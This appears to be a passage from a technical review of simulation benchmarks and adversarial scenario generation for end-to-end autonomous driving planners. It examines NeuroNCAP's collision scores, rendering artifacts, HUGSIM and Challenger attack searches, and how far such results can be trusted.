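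Each run starts slightly more than four seconds before the collision that would occur if nobody changed speed or steering. The policy also receives images from before the start, so its memory isn't empty. Every scenario runs 100 times with random changes to the target's position, heading and speed. In the stationary scenarios, Ljungbergh and colleagues shift the target by 5–10 m along the road and 0.5–1.5 m across it, and turn it by 0.5–1.0 radians (29–57°).

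Each policy is run 2,000 times, 100 times in each of 20 scenarios. If the runs were independent, the standard error of a collision rate near 50% would be about one percentage point. But runs of the same scenario share the same street, the same target and many of the same rendering errors, so the benchmark covers only 20 distinct situations.

### From impact speed to score

A run without a collision scores 5. A run with a collision scores

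4 · max(0, 1 − *v*ᵢ/*v*ᵣ),

where *v*ᵢ is the relative speed of the two vehicles at impact and *v*ᵣ is the relative speed at which they would have collided if the policy had done nothing. Suppose the ego vehicle drives at 10 m/s and an oncoming car at 8 m/s, so *v*ᵣ is 18 m/s. If the ego vehicle brakes to a standstill, the other car hits it at 8 m/s and the run scores 4 × (1 − 8/18) = 2.2. If the ego vehicle swerves without braking and the two cars scrape past each other at 17 m/s, the run scores 0.2. The formula ignores how much of the two cars touches, so a scrape at full speed scores about as badly as a full head-on crash.

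### Planners that drove into the target

Ljungbergh and colleagues tested UniAD and VAD, which both plan three seconds ahead, using the published weights. UniAD normally has a post-processing step in which a solver moves the planned waypoints away from where the network predicts other road users will be. VAD has no such step, so they built one for it and tested both planners with and without post-processing.

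They also tested a simple rule that holds a constant speed until UniAD or VAD detects an object in a corridor ahead, and then brakes. The corridor extends 2 m to each side and as far forward as the ego vehicle travels in two seconds. The table gives the collision rates. The average weights the three scenario types equally, although half the scenarios are stationary.

| Planner | Stationary | Frontal | Side | Average | Score |
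|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, no post-processing | 87.8% | 98.4% | 79.6% | 88.6% | 0.73 |
| VAD, no post-processing | 96.2% | 99.6% | 81.6% | 92.5% | 0.66 |
| UniAD, post-processing | 34.8% | 92.4% | 78.8% | 68.7% | 1.84 |
| VAD, post-processing | 28.7% | 73.6% | 49.8% | 50.7% | 2.75 |
| Braking rule, UniAD's detections | 9.6% | 100% | 100% | 69.9% | 2.65 |
| Braking rule, VAD's detections | 6.0% | 100% | 100% | 68.7% | 2.67 |

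Without post-processing, the planners hardly braked. UniAD's frontal score was 0.10, and the 1.6% of runs without a crash account for 0.08 of that, so the other runs must have crashed at nearly the full reference speed. According to Ljungbergh and colleagues, the planned path typically ran straight through a target the network had detected, even as the ego vehicle came closer.

Post-processing prevented most of the stationary crashes but caused a few others. The solver doesn't fully account for the size of the ego vehicle, so some corrections were too small and the cars scraped each other. It also moves each waypoint separately. In some runs it pushed waypoints to the far side of the target, and the ego vehicle steered into the target and accelerated just before the impact.

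The collision rate and the score can rank planners differently. The braking rule crashes about as often as UniAD with post-processing, but scores 2.65 to UniAD's 1.84 because it crashes at lower speeds.

### Evidence that the planners were at fault

Ljungbergh and colleagues conclude that the planners failed because the scenarios were unlike their training data, and that the rendering was good enough. Part of their evidence is that the braking rule, using the same rendered images, nearly always stopped for a stationary target.

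Both planners also ran in open loop on the 14 original drives, once with real images and once with rendered ones. UniAD's average distance from the human path over three seconds was 1.16 m on real images and 1.24 m on rendered ones, and VAD's was 1.01 m and 1.16 m. UniAD's detection score (NDS) went from 49.0 on real images to 48.9 on rendered ones, while VAD's fell from 44.9 to 41.3.

No real images exist for the closed-loop runs, so the researchers measured how often each network detected the target. The table gives this recall by distance.

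| Scenario and network | 5–15 m | 15–25 m | 25–35 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary, UniAD | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Stationary, VAD | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.70 |
| Frontal, UniAD | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Frontal, VAD | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| Side, UniAD | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.65 |
| Side, VAD | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.44 |

### Gaps in the argument

The braking rule is an informative control only in the stationary scenarios. At speed *v* in m/s, it starts braking 2*v* metres before the target, which requires a deceleration of *v*/4, or 2.5 m/s² at 10 m/s. That is easy if the detector finds the target, which it did in 90–94% of the runs. UniAD's own planner received the same images through the same perception network and crashed in 88% of the runs.

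In the frontal scenarios, the rule would crash in every run even with perfect images, because the target keeps approaching, so its score is more informative than its collision rate. If every run ends in a crash, a score of 1.80 means that the impact speed was on average 45% below the reference. When both vehicles drive equally fast, stopping completely reduces the impact speed by 50%, so the rule must have detected the target and braked in most runs. In the side scenarios, the corridor is too narrow for the rule to stop in time, because a car crossing at 5 m/s moves from the edge of the corridor to its middle in 0.4 seconds.

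The open-loop comparison covers only the recorded path with every vehicle in its recorded place, the conditions in which NeuRAD works best. It also compares plans by their distance from the human path, which can hide larger differences between the plans themselves, such as those Wu and colleagues found for UniAD.

The images may also have little influence on these plans. *VaViM and VaVAM* (Bartoccioni, Ramzi and colleagues, 2025) points to AD-MLP, a small network that receives only the ego vehicle's own motion and can match far more complex planners in open-loop tests. If UniAD and VAD also mostly continue their current motion, their plans will hardly change, however poor the images are. That would also explain why they drove into the target at constant speed, and it would be a fault in the policies. The small open-loop gap is therefore weak evidence that the images are faithful.

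Ljungbergh and colleagues counted a detection if its box overlapped the target at all or if the two centres were less than 2 m apart. They chose this lenient measure of recall to separate rendering failures from ordinary errors in estimating distance. An error within this limit can still change what a planner should do. If the detector places a stopped car 2 m too far to one side, an ego vehicle 1.9 m wide appears to have 10 cm to spare and could drive straight on.

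The paper describes recall at 5–25 m as above 80%, but VAD's was only 64% at 15–25 m in the side scenarios. It attributes this to VAD's range, which ends 15 m to either side of the ego vehicle. If the ego vehicle drives at 5 m/s and the target crosses at 7 m/s, the target is 16 m to the side when the two are 20 m apart, so VAD cannot report it. The low figure therefore probably reflects VAD's design more than NeuRAD's images, but recall at that distance is not evidence of good rendering either.

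Rendering artifacts could explain why UniAD's recall in the frontal scenarios fell from 0.97 at 15–25 m to 0.83 at 5–15 m, although a closer car should be easier to detect. Ljungbergh and colleagues acknowledge clearly visible artifacts on close vehicles but did not see them harm detection. These close-range artifacts cannot have caused most of the crashes, because the planned path already ran through the target from further away. Errors in the target's lighting, shadow or height still could have caused them.

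The recall figures also stop at 35 m. If both vehicles drive at 8 m/s, the target in a frontal run starts 64 m away and comes within 35 m after 1.8 of the four seconds. Nobody measured recall during those 1.8 seconds, when a swerve would be easiest.

### A detected target and a disturbed planner

The planning modules in UniAD and VAD take internal feature vectors as input, not a list of detected boxes. A rendering artifact could disturb those features even when the detection module still finds the car, so high recall makes a rendering fault less likely but doesn't rule it out.

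Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, repeated the analysis for DiffusionDrive, a planner that generates several candidate trajectories with a diffusion model and executes the best one. They counted the target as detected in a run if recall at 5–35 m was at least 0.5. By this measure, 95.9% of the crashes were what they call planning failures, in which DiffusionDrive had detected the target. The share changed only to 97.8% with a threshold of 0.3 and to 89.3% with a threshold of 0.7.

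A threshold of 0.5 counts a target as detected even if the detector missed it in half of the frames, and such gaps could well disrupt a planner that uses earlier frames. In the stationary scenarios, however, the detector missed the target in 10.2% of the runs, and DiffusionDrive crashed in none of them. It may have stopped far from the target, where recall is lower, or it may have reacted to features that never became a detection. In either case, the detector's output does not reliably show what the planner responded to.

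A better control would remove the images from the test. Seyam and colleagues built most of what this requires. They copied the planning module of each planner, froze its weights, and trained a small network to compute its input features from the true positions of the road users. They used these copies to find new attacks but did not report running them on NeuroNCAP's scenarios. If a copy crashed there as often as the original planner, the rendering could hardly be the cause. However, the copies don't fully reproduce the originals' behavior. On real nuScenes frames, DiffusionDrive's copy predicted only 54% of the planner's collisions.

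### Time and room to escape

Ljungbergh and colleagues designed the scenarios by hand and consider a policy unsafe if it cannot handle all of them, but they don't report testing whether a reference driver could avoid the crashes. Simple geometry suggests that most of them were avoidable. The three examples below assume that the driver takes one second to react and that the run starts four seconds before impact.

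When the tested car drives at 10 m/s, the stationary target is 40 m away at the start and 30 m away when braking begins. To stop in time, the car must brake at 1.7 m/s², as in an ordinary stop at a traffic light. If the random shift puts the target 10 m closer, the car must brake at 2.5 m/s².

In a scripted side collision, the ego vehicle might drive at 8 m/s while a 4.5 m long car crosses its path at 5 m/s. The crossing car clears the path 0.64 seconds after the scripted impact time, so the ego vehicle can avoid the collision by arriving that much later. Braking at about 0.8 m/s² is enough.

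To avoid a frontal collision, the ego vehicle has to move about 2.5 m sideways in three seconds. Steering out and straightening again takes a sideways acceleration of about 1.1 m/s² (four times the distance divided by the time squared). VAD has much less time because its range ends 30 m ahead. If both vehicles are driving at 8 m/s, the target comes into range 1.9 seconds before impact. Even if VAD reacts within half a second, it needs a sideways acceleration of about 5 m/s², which is violent but physically possible.

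The frontal example assumes 2.5 m of free space beside the lane. NeuroNCAP's score doesn't depend on whether this space is road or pavement, because it counts only collisions. The reference driver that Xiao and colleagues used would not distinguish the two either. It can only brake, so it would hit the target in every frontal scenario, and the policy's crashes in those scenarios would not count against it.

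Later results indicate that nearly all collisions in the stationary and side scenarios were avoidable in the simulator. After further training by Seyam and colleagues, SparseDrive, another end-to-end planner, scored 5.00 in the stationary scenarios and 4.91 in the side scenarios, but only 4.01 in the frontal ones. Its average collision rate across the three types was 12.2%, so it must still have crashed in 27% to 35% of the frontal runs.

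A collision may be unavoidable in some of those runs. Seyam and colleagues checked their generated attacks by searching for an escape path that stays on the road, starts after a one-second delay and passes the attacker with at least 4 m to spare. They found no such path for 15% of the attacks and discarded those. A few unavoidable runs matter much more for a planner that crashes in 12% of runs than they did when planners crashed 90% of the time. Nobody has published the same check for NeuroNCAP.

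### Targets that do not react

The target follows its script whatever the ego vehicle does, as in Euro NCAP's tests. This makes runs comparable between policies, but NeuroNCAP's collision rates do not estimate how often a policy would crash in similar encounters on a real road. A real driver who has drifted across the centre line may steer back, and one who is crossing may brake. Many of the simulated crashes would then not happen. A driver who steers back could also collide with an ego vehicle that has just swerved to the same side, a crash that the benchmark never produces.

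NeuroNCAP also removes all other traffic, so hard braking has no downside. Seyam and colleagues tested this indirectly by training DiffusionDrive on scripted attacks with different example responses. DiffusionDrive's collision rate fell from 37.5% to 33.1% when the example was always to brake as hard as possible, and to 30.8%, only slightly lower, when the examples were escape paths computed for each attack. They attribute the good result for braking to the lack of cross traffic.

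Other simulators keep the recorded traffic and have the opposite problem. *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (2026) tests a policy on 150 scenes in AlpaSim, a simulator that renders reconstructed real drives. Without emergency braking, the policy caused a collision in 35 scenes. With emergency braking, 9 of those 35 scenes received full marks, 9 still had a collision that was the policy's fault, and in 11 another car hit the ego vehicle from behind. In the other 6, the ego vehicle strayed too far from its path or made too little progress. According to *Lao Siji*, the other vehicles in this AlpaSim challenge only replay the log, so some of the 11 rear-end collisions would probably not happen with an attentive driver behind.

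Testers can limit this problem by separating collisions by fault. *Senna-2* (2026) reports both an overall collision rate and a rate for collisions caused by the ego vehicle's decisions, measured in Gaussian-splatting scenes. NeuroNCAP reports only one collision rate, even though the target vehicle would legally be at fault in its frontal scenarios.

### Scores since 2024

Several groups have tested newer policies on NeuroNCAP, including Bartoccioni and colleagues with VaVAM. VaVAM learned to predict video from more than 1,700 hours of driving footage and then learned to imitate recorded human paths. It uses only the front camera and needs no human labels. Without post-processing, its largest version crashed in 57.9% of runs. It crashed in 56.8% of frontal runs, compared with 73.6% for VAD, but in 75.6% of side runs, partly because crossing traffic enters the front camera's view late.

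*Reasoning-VLA* (2025), a policy built on a vision-language model, crashed in 59.4% of runs. Further training on nuScenes clips improved its results slightly in the stationary scenarios but lowered its overall score. The table also includes results from two 2026 studies that trained existing planners on simulated attacks, one by Seyam and colleagues and the other, *CriticalScenes*, by Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang.

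| Policy | Tested by | Score | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, post-processing | Ljungbergh and colleagues | 1.84 | 68.7% |
| UniAD, post-processing | Bartoccioni and colleagues | 2.08 | 61.1% |
| UniAD | Theocharous and colleagues | 1.82 | 66.7% |
| UniAD, trained on attacks | Theocharous and colleagues | 1.94 | 65.2% |
| Reasoning-VLA | *Reasoning-VLA* | 2.25 | 59.4% |
| VaVAM | Bartoccioni and colleagues | 2.46 | 57.9% |
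| SparseDrive | Theocharous and colleagues | 3.00 | 52.7% |
| SparseDrive, trained on attacks | Theocharous and colleagues | 3.96 | 28.2% |
| SparseDrive | Seyam and colleagues | 4.01 | 28.0% |
| SparseDrive, trained on attacks | Seyam and colleagues | 4.64 | 12.2% |
| DiffusionDrive | Seyam and colleagues | 3.62 | 37.5% |
| DiffusionDrive, trained on attacks | Seyam and colleagues | 4.39 | 19.2% |

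Different groups can report very different results for the same policy. UniAD's collision rate varies by 7.6 percentage points across groups, about five times its 1.5-point improvement from training on attacks. Before any extra training, SparseDrive crashed in 52.7% of runs in one study and 28.0% in the other. The results differ most in the stationary scenarios. Theocharous and colleagues report collisions in 56.3% of them, while Seyam and colleagues report a score of 4.935 out of 5, which implies collisions in at most 6.5%, because each crash lowers a run's score by at least one point.

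NeuroNCAP comes with trained rendering models, so differences in the images are an unlikely explanation. The groups may have run the planner differently, for example with different settings for its memory or for how it chooses the final trajectory. Neither study explains the discrepancy, so only comparisons within one study are reliable.

Differences in the navigation command could have a similar effect. *Pseudo-Expert Regularized Offline RL for End-to-End Autonomous Driving in Photorealistic Closed-Loop Environments* (2025) fixed the command to "straight" in NeuroNCAP's scenarios so that it would not force the ego vehicle back onto its route while the vehicle was avoiding the target.

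### High scores for leaving the road

Bartoccioni and colleagues found by accident that a policy can score well without driving well. A faulty, noisy version of their model steered away from the road, never met the target and scored above 4.0, better than any policy in 2024. They therefore propose also measuring the average distance from the intended path and the share of the distance to the goal that the ego vehicle covers.

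The results for the frontal scenarios suggest that the problem is not limited to one model. They cover UniAD and nine versions of VaVAM with different network sizes and amounts of training data. Policies that kept closer to the intended path crashed more often, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between distance from the path and collision rate. The VaVAM version that strayed most was on average 2.6 m from the path and crashed in 44.4% of runs, while UniAD was 1.1 m away and crashed in 78.8%.

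A policy that swerves well will have a larger average distance from the path, because avoiding a head-on collision requires leaving it. But a policy that drives inaccurately will also stray from the path, and will miss some targets by luck. Measuring the distance in the same scene without the target would distinguish the two, because only the inaccurate policy would still stray. VaVAM's collision rate tended to rise with more training, although its open-loop accuracy improved. Bartoccioni and colleagues suspect that better-trained versions follow the human path too rigidly to swerve.

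### Better planning from the same images

The two studies from 2026 provide the best evidence so far on whether NeuRAD's images caused the crashes, because both improved the planning module and left the perception network unchanged. Theocharous and colleagues rebuilt 53 nuScenes drives with Gaussian splatting and put one recorded vehicle on a collision course in each new scenario. They computed an escape path for every attack and fine-tuned UniAD and SparseDrive on 100 of these scenarios. SparseDrive chooses its plan from 18 prototype trajectories, and they added nine more from the escape paths.

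Adding the new prototypes alone raised SparseDrive's collision rate from 52.7% to 57.0%, but training on the attacks then lowered it to 28.2%. Over the same period, its recall of the target rose only from 93.5% to 96.7%. UniAD barely improved in closed loop, although its average error on simulated attacks in open loop fell from 16.8 m to 2.0 m. SparseDrive's result is probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers seem to have used the test itself to choose the model. They kept the version from the second of five training passes because it performed best in closed loop.

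Seyam and colleagues trained each planner on 50 attacks found by an automated search against that planner. They repeated the training with three random seeds, and every run beat the original planner. SparseDrive's rate of 12.2% is the lowest among these studies. SparseDrive's results on ordinary nuScenes driving hardly changed, so it had not simply learned to brake everywhere.

In both studies, the improved SparseDrive processed NeuRAD's images with the same perception network as before and avoided many more of the crashes, so the features computed from those images must have contained enough information for a better decision. The planners are also unlikely to have adapted to NeuRAD's artifacts, because neither study trained on images from NeuRAD. Theocharous and colleagues used Gaussian splatting followed by a repair model, and Seyam and colleagues used a video generator.

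This evidence does not establish why the original planners failed, because further training can also compensate for a disturbance that real images would not have caused. A planner may have learned to brake or swerve for anything that looks out of place, including the unnatural edge of a reconstructed car. Running the trained planner through NeuroNCAP's scenes with a harmless target, such as a reconstructed car parked beside the road, would test for this. If the planner braked for that car but not for a real one in the same position, part of its improvement would come from reacting to flaws in the rendering.

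## Searching for harmful trajectories with rendered images

NeuroNCAP uses hand-written collision scenarios. A search instead tries many paths for an actor and keeps the most harmful ones, as AdvSim did with edited lidar sweeps. This can expose weaknesses in scenarios that nobody thought to script. But the search keeps any path on which the policy fails, even if the simulated images caused the failure.

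Searching with camera images is also slow. Rendering a 20-second, six-camera test for each of 1,000 paths takes 2.4 hours with a fast Gaussian-splatting renderer and 53 hours with UniSim, and the policy must also process the images. Many search methods therefore compare candidate paths on a map and render only the one they choose. This also makes rendering errors less common in the results, because the search cannot favor a path whose flawed images confuse the policy.

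### Repainting objects through the renderer

A neural renderer is differentiable, so a program can calculate how much each pixel would change if some property of the scene changed slightly. In *Generating Transferable Adversarial Simulation Scenarios for Self-Driving via Neural Rendering*, Abeysirigoonawardena, Xie and colleagues (2023) used this to attack a policy through its images. They trained a NeRF on 1,800 images of a three-way junction in CARLA and placed two small cars and three fire hydrants in it by hand. A program then repainted these objects to make the ego vehicle stray from its lane.

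Let *x*ₜ be the ego vehicle's position and heading at step *t*, *θ* the objects' colours, and *F* one round of the closed loop, so that *x*ₜ₊₁ = *F*(*x*ₜ, *θ*). The program maximises *D* = Σₜ *d*(*x*ₜ), the distance from the lane centre added up over the drive. It runs the drive once, then works backwards from the last step:

*λ*ₜ = ∂*d*/∂*x*ₜ + (∂*F*/∂*x*ₜ)ᵀ *λ*ₜ₊₁,  ∂*D*/∂*θ* = Σₜ (∂*F*/∂*θ*)ᵀ *λ*ₜ₊₁.

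*λ*ₜ measures how much the total deviation would grow if the ego vehicle were in a slightly different position at step *t*. It consists of only three numbers, so the program doesn't have to store every intermediate value of every rendered image. The program adjusts the colours in the direction of ∂*D*/∂*θ* and repeats the drive, and it does this 50 times. When the program calculates ∂*F*/∂*x*ₜ, it ignores how the image changes when the ego vehicle moves. According to Abeysirigoonawardena and colleagues, including this effect makes the objective so uneven that it no longer leads to practical attacks.

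The paper is inconsistent about what the program optimised. The description of the experiments mentions both the colours and the positions of the objects, but the appendix lists only colour values (about five million for one hydrant) and covers positions in a separate test. The main results therefore appear to come from texture alone. The objects stayed still during each drive, so the experiments did not test adversarial trajectories, but they show what can happen when a program optimises through a renderer.

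The researchers trained the policy themselves. It was a small network that could steer but not brake, since the speed was constant. They used 120,000 training images from CARLA and 60,000 from the NeRF scene so that small visual differences alone would not make it fail. For a physical test, they built a second NeRF of an indoor track and trained a policy for a small remote-controlled car. The attack in this test was a coloured square, which they either pasted into the car's live camera image or displayed on a monitor beside the track. The table gives the total deviation.

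| Test | No attack | Attack in the NeRF scene | Same attack in the target environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, straight on | 1,166 | 2,347 | 1,702 |
| CARLA, right turn | 1,315 | 4,105 | 2,101 |
| CARLA, left turn | 1,448 | 4,125 | 2,240 |
| Small car, square pasted into the image | 48 | 157 | 248 |
| Small car, square on a monitor | 48 | 157 | 76 |

In CARLA, between 28% and 45% of the extra deviation remained. The researchers attribute the loss to visual imperfections in the NeRF scene. The CARLA test changed only the background, because the program still rendered the repainted objects from their NeRF models and pasted them into CARLA's images, so the test cannot reveal errors in the objects themselves. Likewise, pasting the square into the small car's image does not test how a camera would see it. A real camera recorded the attack only in the monitor test, where results varied widely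 between attempts (mean 76, standard deviation 48). The car left the track on some of these runs, but never did so with randomly coloured squares.

In the separate test of object positions, the program drew five random arrangements of the objects and improved each with ten gradient steps, because the total deviation jumped erratically as an object moved. It also optimised the textures. By then, the policy had been trained on the earlier attacks. On the right turn, the attack raised the deviation from 1,648 to 2,682 in the NeRF scene and to 2,707 in CARLA, so the full effect transferred to the simulator. On the straight route, it raised the deviation from 1,248 to 1,377 in the NeRF scene, but the deviation in CARLA was 1,194, lower than without an attack.

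Training on the texture attacks had reduced the deviation in CARLA to between 1,250 and 1,419 on the three routes, about the same as without an attack. Abeysirigoonawardena and colleagues conclude that the retrained policy was no longer susceptible. This is true for the old attacks, but the result on the right turn came from a new search against a policy that had already been trained this way.

### Choosing the attacker's path during the drive

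The HUGSIM simulator of Zhou and colleagues plans the attacking car's path while the policy is driving. The program generates a set of smooth curves to a grid of possible end positions and discards those that a car could not follow. It also predicts the ego vehicle's path from its current state. It then picks the curve *i* with the lowest cost,

*C*ᵢ = minₜ |*s*ₜᵉᵍᵒ − *s*ₜⁱ| + *λ* · *n*ᵢ.

Here *s*ₜᵉᵍᵒ is the predicted state of the ego vehicle and *s*ₜⁱ that of the attacker, so the first term is the smallest distance between them. *n*ᵢ is the number of other vehicles that the attacker would come too close to, and *λ* is the penalty for each. If *λ* is 10, the sum is 1.5 for a path that passes 1.5 m from the ego vehicle and avoids all other vehicles. For a path that comes within 0.3 m but also comes too close to a third car, the sum is 10.3, so the program rejects it.

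The program replans the attacker's path during the drive, so if the ego vehicle brakes, the attacker aims for its new position. Testers can make the attack milder by replanning less often or by choosing at random among the best few paths. The cost function does not account for whether a careful driver could escape the attack.

The benchmark covers more than 70 recorded drives from KITTI-360, Waymo, nuScenes and PandaSet. The number of scenarios is over 400 according to the abstract and more than 300 according to the conclusion. Easy scenarios are static or replay the recorded drive. Medium ones add ordinary traffic, such as a slow car ahead or one that stops suddenly. Hard and extreme ones add attackers, including oncoming cars that steer at the ego vehicle and cars that cut in.

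HUGSIM's driving score is a PDM score without the progress term, averaged over the drive and multiplied by the share of the route completed. The table shows it on a scale of 0 to 100. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) is the source of the 2026 results. Rowe, Girgis and colleagues added DrivoR, a recent transformer-based planner, and their own Gigapixel-DrivoR. They trained Gigapixel-DrivoR to drive among copies of itself in a simplified world of boxes, then adapted it to real images.

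| Policy | Year | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 2024 | 48.7 | 29.5 | 27.3 | 14.3 |
| UniAD | 2026 | 64.9 | 45.8 | 20.6 | 6.6 |
| VAD | 2024 | 24.3 | 9.9 | 10.4 | 8.2 |
| VAD | 2026 | 36.3 | 9.5 | 8.0 | 11.5 |
| LTF | 2024 | 52.8 | 24.6 | 19.8 | 8.1 |
| LTF | 2026 | 58.9 | 18.0 | 9.8 | 25.9 |
| DrivoR | 2026 | 73.3 | 34.6 | 18.8 | 32.5 |
| Gigapixel-DrivoR | 2026 | 67.4 | 51.9 | 19.1 | 21.6 |

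Over all scenarios, Rowe and colleagues report 38.5 for Gigapixel-DrivoR, 35.7 for DrivoR, 32.7 for UniAD, 23.7 for LTF and 13.4 for VAD. UniAD, LTF and VAD rank in the same order by their 2024 scores averaged over the four levels. But at the extreme level, UniAD did better than LTF in 2024 and far worse in 2026. Differences in the scenarios or in how the two groups ran the policies could explain this reversal. Four of the five policies in 2026 also score higher in extreme scenarios than in hard ones. Scores at a single level are a weak basis for ranking policies on their response to attacks.

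The easy scenarios contain no attacker, so they serve as a control. In 2024, the policies scored between 2.9 and 8.0 on the easy KITTI-360 scenarios, while LTF scored 87.1 on the easy PandaSet scenarios. Zhou and colleagues attribute the low scores to narrow streets, many parked cars and images unlike the policies' training data. Because the policies already fail on KITTI-360 without an attacker, their results there show little about how they respond to one.

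HUGSIM can also record a crash unrelated to the images the policy sees. It detects collisions with walls and other fixed objects by counting the background blobs inside the ego vehicle's bounding box, excluding the road and nearly transparent blobs. Enough stray blobs floating above the road could therefore trigger a collision in empty space. To reduce the number of stray blobs, the researchers changed how the reconstruction learns which object each blob belongs to.

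Some failures look like the policy's fault. Zhou and colleagues report that the policies often detected a car ahead but did nothing until they were very close, then turned sharply. The planners in NeuroNCAP also kept driving towards targets they had detected. But Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge that HUGSIM's images are poor very close to objects, and the attack cost selects paths that bring the attacker as close as possible.

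### Driving each scene twice

Geng, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Driving in Corner Case*, aim the attack at the path a particular policy actually took. In the first run, all other vehicles replay their recorded motion, the policy drives, and the program saves the ego vehicle's path. A prediction model trained on real traffic then proposes 32 possible paths for one surrounding vehicle and gives each a probability. The program scores each path *τ* by

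Score(*τ*) = *p* · *c*^*w*_c · e^(−*w*_j·*J*),  with *c* = *γ*^(*t*_c − 1).

*p* is the path's probability. *t*_c is the time step at which the adversarial vehicle would first hit the ego vehicle if the ego vehicle followed its saved path, and *γ* is a number between 0 and 1, so earlier collisions score higher. *J* measures how jerkily the adversarial vehicle accelerates. The weights *w*_c and *w*_j set how much the collision and the jerkiness count. In the second run, the adversarial vehicle follows the highest-scoring path while the policy drives the ego vehicle again.

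The weights affect how realistic the attacks are. The paper doesn't state the values of *γ* and the weights, so the numbers in this example are invented. Let *γ* = 0.95, *w*_c = 1 and *w*_j = 1, with ten time steps per second. A gentle lane change has *p* = 0.20 and *J* = 0.2 and would hit the ego vehicle at step 21. Its *c* is 0.95²⁰ = 0.36 and its score is 0.20 × 0.36 × 0.82 = 0.059. A violent swerve has *p* = 0.05 and *J* = 0.6 and would hit at step 11. Its *c* is 0.60 and its score is 0.05 × 0.60 × 0.55 = 0.016, so the program chooses the lane change. With *w*_c = 4, the lane change scores 0.0027 and the swerve scores 0.0035, so the program chooses the swerve.

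Geng and colleagues tested UniAD and VAD on 500 recorded traffic segments from Waymo's motion dataset. An image generator produced the camera views from the map and vehicle positions. The policies replanned twice a second.

| | UniAD, no attack | UniAD, attack | VAD, no attack | VAD, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-collision score | 0.892 | 0.550 | 0.854 | 0.574 |
| Route completed | 0.905 | 0.679 | 0.848 | 0.648 |
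| Driving score | 0.683 | 0.356 | 0.615 | 0.340 |
| Segments completed | 86.7% | 39.8% | 80.6% | 40.8% |

The driving score, the average PDM score multiplied by the share of the route completed, fell by 48% for UniAD and 45% for VAD. The attack targets the path from the first run, so a policy can avoid a collision by slowing down or changing course in the second. Even so, both policies completed only about two in five segments. Some of the failures may have been unavoidable, because the formula does not account for whether a careful driver could have avoided the collision.

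Geng and colleagues attribute the failures to the attacks rather than the images because the images look realistic in an example where both policies collide. There is reason to doubt this, since in their own measurements UniAD's detection mAP on nuScenes scenes fell by about half, from 37.93 with real images to 18.46 with generated ones. The drop was smaller for static parts of the scene, where the overlap between predicted and true drivable area fell from 69.2% to 63.1%.

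UniAD could still drive with these images, since it completed 86.7% of the segments without an attack. But when the other cars follow their recorded paths, few of them get in the way, so a detector can miss many vehicles and cause few crashes. In an attack, missing one particular car can be enough to cause a crash. The failures may therefore come from the policies' planning, from the halved detection score or from both, and the runs without an attack cannot show which.

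### Searching first and rendering afterwards

*Challenger* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) finds the attacker's path before it makes any images. It starts from recorded nuScenes drives and picks a random vehicle as the attacker. A diffusion model trained on the paths of real cars in another dataset, nuPlan, proposes paths a human might drive. A controller and a bicycle model then simulate how the attacking vehicle would move when following each proposed path.

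A scoring function penalises attacker paths that leave the road or hit anything, including the ego vehicle, and rewards paths that come close to the ego vehicle. The program resamples the best paths, adds some noise, uses the diffusion model to turn them back into plausible paths and scores them again. After a fixed number of rounds it keeps the best path. It discards the scene if the attacker hits anything or if the ego vehicle could not pass safely by following the human driver's recorded path. As in AdvSim, each remaining scene has at least one known safe path for the ego vehicle. Neither HUGSIM's attack cost nor Geng and colleagues' score guarantees this.

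The video generator MagicDriveDiT produces the views from all six cameras only after this step. Xu and colleagues considered rendering every candidate and testing a policy on it, but found that this took too much computation.

They scored four policies in open loop. The table shows how often the planned paths collided, averaged over horizons of one, two and three seconds. The "Re-rendered" row is the set the paper labels nuScenes-val-R. It appears to contain the ordinary drives with images from the same generator, since the paper cites this table to support its choice of generator.

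| Images | UniAD | VAD | SparseDrive | DiffusionDrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real drives | 0.29% | 0.26% | 0.107% | 0.099% |
| Re-rendered | 0.32% | 0.37% | 0.156% | 0.163% |
| Challenger's attacks | 3.95% | 7.05% | 1.026% | 1.671% |

On this reading, the generator alone multiplied the collision rates by 1.1 to 1.6, and the attacks multiplied the re-rendered rates by another 6.6 to 19. AdvSim had no such control. The control still doesn't cover the views that matter most, because few cars in ordinary drives come as close or turn as sharply as the attackers do, and the generator may render those views worse.

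As in AdvSim's open-loop tests, most of the planned collisions came late, when a vehicle in closed loop would already have replanned. Under attack, SparseDrive's collision rate was 0.03% within one second and 2.43% within three. VAD had the highest rate of any policy, 9.08% at three seconds, but more than 90% of its plans avoided a collision. Geng and colleagues' closed-loop results for VAD are far worse, partly because a closed-loop run continues until something goes wrong.

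### Why a search collects rendering errors

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a program tries 1,000 paths for an attacking car in one scene. The policy would really fail on 5 of them, and it fails on 10 others only because of rendering artifacts. The program reports 15 failures, two thirds of them spurious, even though artifacts cause failures on only 1% of the paths. The renderer's good performance on the other 985 paths doesn't make the list more reliable, because the list includes only failures.

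The share of spurious failures rises as real ones become rarer. If further training reduces the real failures from 5 to 1 but leaves the 10 caused by artifacts, 10 of the 11 remaining failures (91%) are spurious. The simulator therefore becomes less informative as the policy improves, and an engineer who keeps training on the failures it finds would increasingly be teaching the policy to cope with artifacts.

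A search that keeps only the single worst path has the same problem. Suppose the measured harm of a path is the sum of its real effect on the ego vehicle's position and an independent rendering error, and that across all paths these are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviations of 2 m and 1 m. The measured values have a standard deviation of √(2² + 1²) = 2.24 m. The worst of 1,000 paths lies on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, at 7.25 m. Rendering error accounts for 1²/(2² + 1²) = 20% of this, or 1.45 m, so it exaggerates the real effect of 5.8 m by a quarter. A tester who checks the renderer on typical paths would find no bias, because the error averages zero over all 1,000 paths.

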